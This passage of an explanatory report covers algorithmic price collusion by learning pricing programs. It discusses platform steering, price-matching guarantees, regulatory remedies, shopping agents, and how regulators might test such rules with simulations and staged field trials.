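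Simple steering makes a price cut more profitable, but patient sellers can still charge the same high price and share the buyers between them. The dynamic version makes it harder for rivals to punish a price cut. Suppose a platform in the 10-to-20 market uses it with a margin of 5. If two sellers share the market at 20, each earns 500 a round on average. One of them cuts to 19, earns 900 and then drops to 15. The rival can now win back buyers only by undercutting that price by more than 5, which means charging less than 10 and selling below cost. The first seller can stay at 15 and earn 500 a round indefinitely, so it keeps the extra 400 from the first cut and loses nothing afterward. Each seller therefore has a reason to cut first, however patient they are.

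The table shows results for two programs with a discount factor of 0.95. Simple steering applies to all buyers. For the dynamic version, the table gives the best result, which came from steering 96% to 99% of buyers.

| | Products differ more | Products differ less |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive price | 1.47 | 1.10 |
| Programs' price without steering | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| Simple steering: change in price | −7% | −8% |
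| Simple steering: change in consumer surplus | −7% | +35% |
| Dynamic steering: change in price | −18% | −15% |
| Dynamic steering: change in consumer surplus | +25% | +75% |

In the first column, simple steering lowered prices but left buyers worse off, because hiding a seller removes a product that some of them would have preferred. Buyers did better when the programs were less patient. With a discount factor of 0.85, buyers gained whenever the platform steered at least 73% of them.

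The dynamic version did better, but not as well as the theory predicts. With a discount factor of 0.99 and products that differ more, it did not help buyers at any level of steering. It also worked much less well when the platform steered every buyer. A program that had lost the favoured place then sold nothing over a wide range of prices, so it could not learn from its profits whether to raise or lower its price. Price matching creates a similar problem for a program whose posted price is above its rival's. Programs that kept track of which seller had the favoured place learned much better, and consumer surplus rose by up to 50% in the market where products differ more.

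A platform may not want to steer buyers this way, because many platforms take a share of revenue, and lower prices reduced revenue per shopper in the simulated markets. With dynamic steering and products that differ more, each 1% increase in consumer surplus would have to attract about 2% more shoppers for the platform to break even. The published version, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), also concludes that the gains may require platforms to treat sellers unequally, which regulators usually discourage.

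Steering could also counteract price-matching guarantees, though nobody seems to have tested this. If one of two matching sellers cuts its price to 19 and the platform shows buyers only that seller, the other has no customers left to claim the match, so the cut earns 900 again.

### Bans, refunds, disclosure and speed limits

A ban on price-matching guarantees would restore the gain from undercutting rivals, but buyers would lose the guarantee's protection and any information it conveys. The case for a ban is strongest where most large sellers promise to match and buyers can claim the lower price without effort. It is weak where a single small shop makes the promise, because its rivals can ignore it. A ban would also achieve less among pricing programs that already keep prices high by retaliating against price cuts. Sellers could replace the promise with software that copies rivals' prices,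 which would be just as harmful if it reacted before anyone could buy at the lower price.

Compulsory automatic refunds could be worse than doing nothing, because they remove the hassle of claiming that can make undercutting profitable. They do seem gentler than a ban, and they did better than a ban in Robbiano's simulations. They make more sense where the promise mainly lets one shop overcharge customers who don't compare prices.

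Ideally, a regulator would inform buyers without informing sellers, but sellers can look up any price that buyers can. The regulator can still choose information that helps buyers more than sellers. For example, an app that tells a driver which nearby station is cheapest reveals less than a live feed of every price, although a seller could rebuild the feed by sending many requests. If only some sellers did this, their unequal information could itself raise prices, as it seems to have done in Melbourne. Where sellers already watch each other's prices closely, as large petrol chains do, publishing prices tells them little new, so the regulator can concentrate on reaching buyers.

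Limits on how fast sellers may change prices would give a price cut more time to attract customers before rivals respond. If a firm discounts future profit at a market interest rate, such as 10% a year, undercutting a price of 20 becomes worthwhile only if the rival cannot respond for almost eight years. But a learning program's discount factor is a setting, and it may be far lower than market interest rates imply. At 0.95 a round, a delay of 15 rounds is enough, or two and a half hours if prices can change every ten minutes. Firms could defeat such a rule by raising the discount factor.

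A better argument for speed limits comes from Brown and MacKay's model, in which prices are higher when some sellers can change prices faster than others. Making all sellers set prices at the same times would remove that difference. But Perth's petrol stations have set their prices at the same time once a day since 2001, and they still learned to raise them together.

### Shopping agents

Shopping agents, programs that buy things for consumers, could change how well these remedies work. An agent can compare every price and claim every refund without any effort from the consumer. Agents should strengthen competition if sellers have made no pricing promises, because they detect every price cut, but if sellers match prices, agents could do the same harm as automatic refunds.

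The outcome may depend on a small detail of the agents' design. Suppose both sellers promise to match prices, and one charges 20 and the other 19. An agent's owner pays 19 whether the agent claims the match from the more expensive seller or buys from the cheaper one. If agents claim the match from their usual seller, the price cut wins no customers and a price of 20 is stable. If they always buy from the seller with the lower posted price, the cut earns 900.

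With prices in cents, the highest stable price would fall from 20 to 10.11 even if only a tenth of buyers used such an agent. Buyers would lose nothing by using one when the sellers are otherwise alike, so a regulator could ask developers to make it the default. This is an inference from a single round, though, and pricing programs that remember past prices could still learn to punish price cuts.

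### Testing a rule before adopting it

A regulator should begin with simulations, which are cheap and cannot harm buyers. It should train programs in the same market with and without the proposed rule, then repeat the comparison under different conditions, because earlier results show that testing in only one setting can be very misleading.

| What to vary | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|
| What programs learn from | Asker and colleagues' programs competed once they had better profit estimates |
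| Learning rate and speed of exploration | Where products differ more, simple steering helped buyers in 13% of settings and dynamic steering in 68% |
| Number of sellers | With three sellers and the same products, simple steering helped in none of the settings and dynamic steering in 98% |
| Sellers' costs | In the 10-to-20 market, a high-cost seller may drop its guarantee before its rival learns to charge more |
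| Buyers who don't claim refunds | They can make undercutting profitable again |

Buyers in the test should have to search for prices, because otherwise the test can't measure the main benefit of a transparency mandate. Sellers should also make the other decisions that searching affects. In Zhao and Berman (2025), *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, programs choose both prices and advertising bids. When searching is hard for buyers, the programs learn to bid less, which lowers their costs and brings prices below the competitive level. A test in which the programs chose only prices would not have shown this effect.

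The programs also need time to adapt. Some should learn under the old rule until their prices settle, then continue under the new one, because real sellers will already have learned under the old rule. After the switch, these programs must start trying other prices again, or they may never adjust. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained programs new rivals, profits dropped and then mostly recovered within 85,000 rounds, or about 19 months at one price change every ten minutes. If a new rule disrupts programs in the same way, a three-month test could end before prices recover, making a temporary fall look lasting.

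As in the proposed test of price-matching guarantees, the regulator should record prices after refunds and force price cuts once training ends. The forced cuts show whether the rule has changed the reward for undercutting or only disrupted the programs temporarily. The regulator should also measure consumer surplus, since steering can lower prices and still leave buyers worse off. Before the test, the regulator should write down which results would lead it to reject the rule. If the rule helps with some kinds of program and hurts with others, the regulator needs to find out which kinds the sellers use.

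A rule that passes should then go to a staged field trial, like the launch of Chile's petrol website but with more groups and longer gaps between them. The regulator could divide the country into many small markets and randomize the order in which they join.

Learning programs also complicate such trials. If a chain uses one program for the whole country, what the program learns in regions with the rule will affect its prices in regions without it, and the comparison will understate the rule's effect. The regulator could require chains to train separate programs for the two groups during the trial. Where chains rarely compete with each other, it could instead assign each chain entirely to one group.

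During the trial, sellers should keep the records that Hartline and colleagues' audit needs. The regulator could also pay some sellers to cut their prices on randomly chosen days and compare how much the cuts earn with and without the rule. That would measure the gain from undercutting without needing to know how the programs work. A good first year would not be enough to show that the rule works, because sellers may take years to adapt to a rule, as Perth's petrol stations did. So the regulator should leave the rule out of a few randomly chosen markets for several years after adopting it elsewhere.
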